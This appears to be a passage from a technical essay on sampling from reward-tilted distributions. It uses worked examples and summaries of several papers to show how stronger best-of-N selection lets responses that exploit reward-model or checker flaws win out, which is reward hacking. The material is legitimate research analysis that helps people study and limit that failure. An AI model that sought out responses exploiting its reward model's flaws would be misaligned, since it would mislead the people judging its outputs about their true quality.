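Sampling accuracy and task accuracy can also improve together. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses SMC to sample from combinations of language models, such as the product of their probabilities. Approximation quality levelled off at about 10 to 25 particles. For two kinds of combination, expected accuracy rose as the first few particles were added and was stable beyond 10.

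### When the highest rewards are mistakes

All these experiments scored the final results by whether the answer was correct. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, the rare responses that determine the soft value may be ones the model overrates. If so, a more accurate estimate of the soft value gives the model's errors their full weight.

Suppose the reward model gives 99.9% of the base model's responses a reward of 0.5, which matches their true worth. The other 0.1% exploit a flaw in the reward model and get a reward of 1, although their true worth is 0. A sampler with β = 0.05 draws N responses and chooses one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward.

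| N | Average estimate V̂ | Chance of choosing a flawed response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 61% | 0.19 |
| Exact tilted distribution | 0.66 | 96% | 0.02 |

With eight samples, the estimate is too low by 0.15 on average, and this error protects the user. As N grows, both the soft value and the approximation to the optimal policy become more accurate, but the true reward falls sharply.

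Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, observed this kind of harm in practice. They gave a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and sampled up to N = 256 responses to each. They chose a response using one of two reward models, and a separate language model judged how harmless it was. With the weaker reward model, always taking the highest-scoring response gave worse results at large N, and choosing at random with weights exp(r/β) reduced this decline. The effect was small in absolute terms, with normalized scores between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. With the stronger reward model, the scores ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85.

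Aminian and colleagues measure the reward model's error with a quantity that is itself a soft value. In the notation here, where β is the inverse of theirs, it is

ε = β log E[exp((r_true − r)²/β)]

with the expectation over the base model's responses. Like any soft value, it moves from the mean squared error to the largest one as β shrinks. They define it for rewards converted to quantiles, but the formula also works for the example above. There, the mean squared error is only 0.001, while ε at β = 0.05 is 0.65. A reward model can therefore look excellent on ordinary responses and still be badly wrong about the ones that matter at small β.

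The theorem bounds how far weighted selection falls short of the best possible true reward. One term in the bound grows with ε and another shrinks as β grows, so an intermediate β can give the best guarantee. The remaining term shrinks as N grows, so the bound improves with more samples and cannot explain why results got worse at large N. The bound is also loose when the best responses are rare. If the top-rated responses have a probability of one in 10,000 under both the true reward and the reward model, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.000025.

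*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, as selection becomes stronger, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, the paper calls the peak the hacking threshold and adjusts the selection strength to stay near it. One of its methods, Best-of-Poisson, closely approximates the tilted distribution, but even sampling exactly from that distribution can take selection past the threshold. The selection strength that gives the highest true reward depends on the reward model's errors, which the soft value does not measure.

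Another remedy is to correct the reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the premise that reward models fail on responses unlike those they were trained on, and applies pessimism, a reinforcement-learning principle that treats uncertain rewards as low. In its experiments, ordinary best-of-N first improved and then got worse as N grew, while the pessimistic version, whose highest scores were more trustworthy, kept improving.

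A pass/fail reward limits the damage but does not remove it, because an automatic checker can pass wrong answers. Suppose a fraction p of the base model's responses are correct and pass, and a fraction f are wrong but pass. At small β, the optimal policy then gives a wrong answer with probability f/(f + p). With f = 0.5%, this probability is 9% for a prompt with p = 5% and 83% for one with p = 0.1%. Lowering β further does not make this worse, unlike in the earlier example, because every passing response has the same weight.

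Wrongly passed answers affect the hardest prompts most. If a prompt has no correct responses and f = 0.5%, eight samples all fail 96% of the time, so a method that drops prompts whose samples all fail will usually discard it. A thousand samples would almost certainly include a wrongly passed answer. At β = 0.01, the estimated soft value would then be close to its exact value of 0.95, and training would reward only mistakes.
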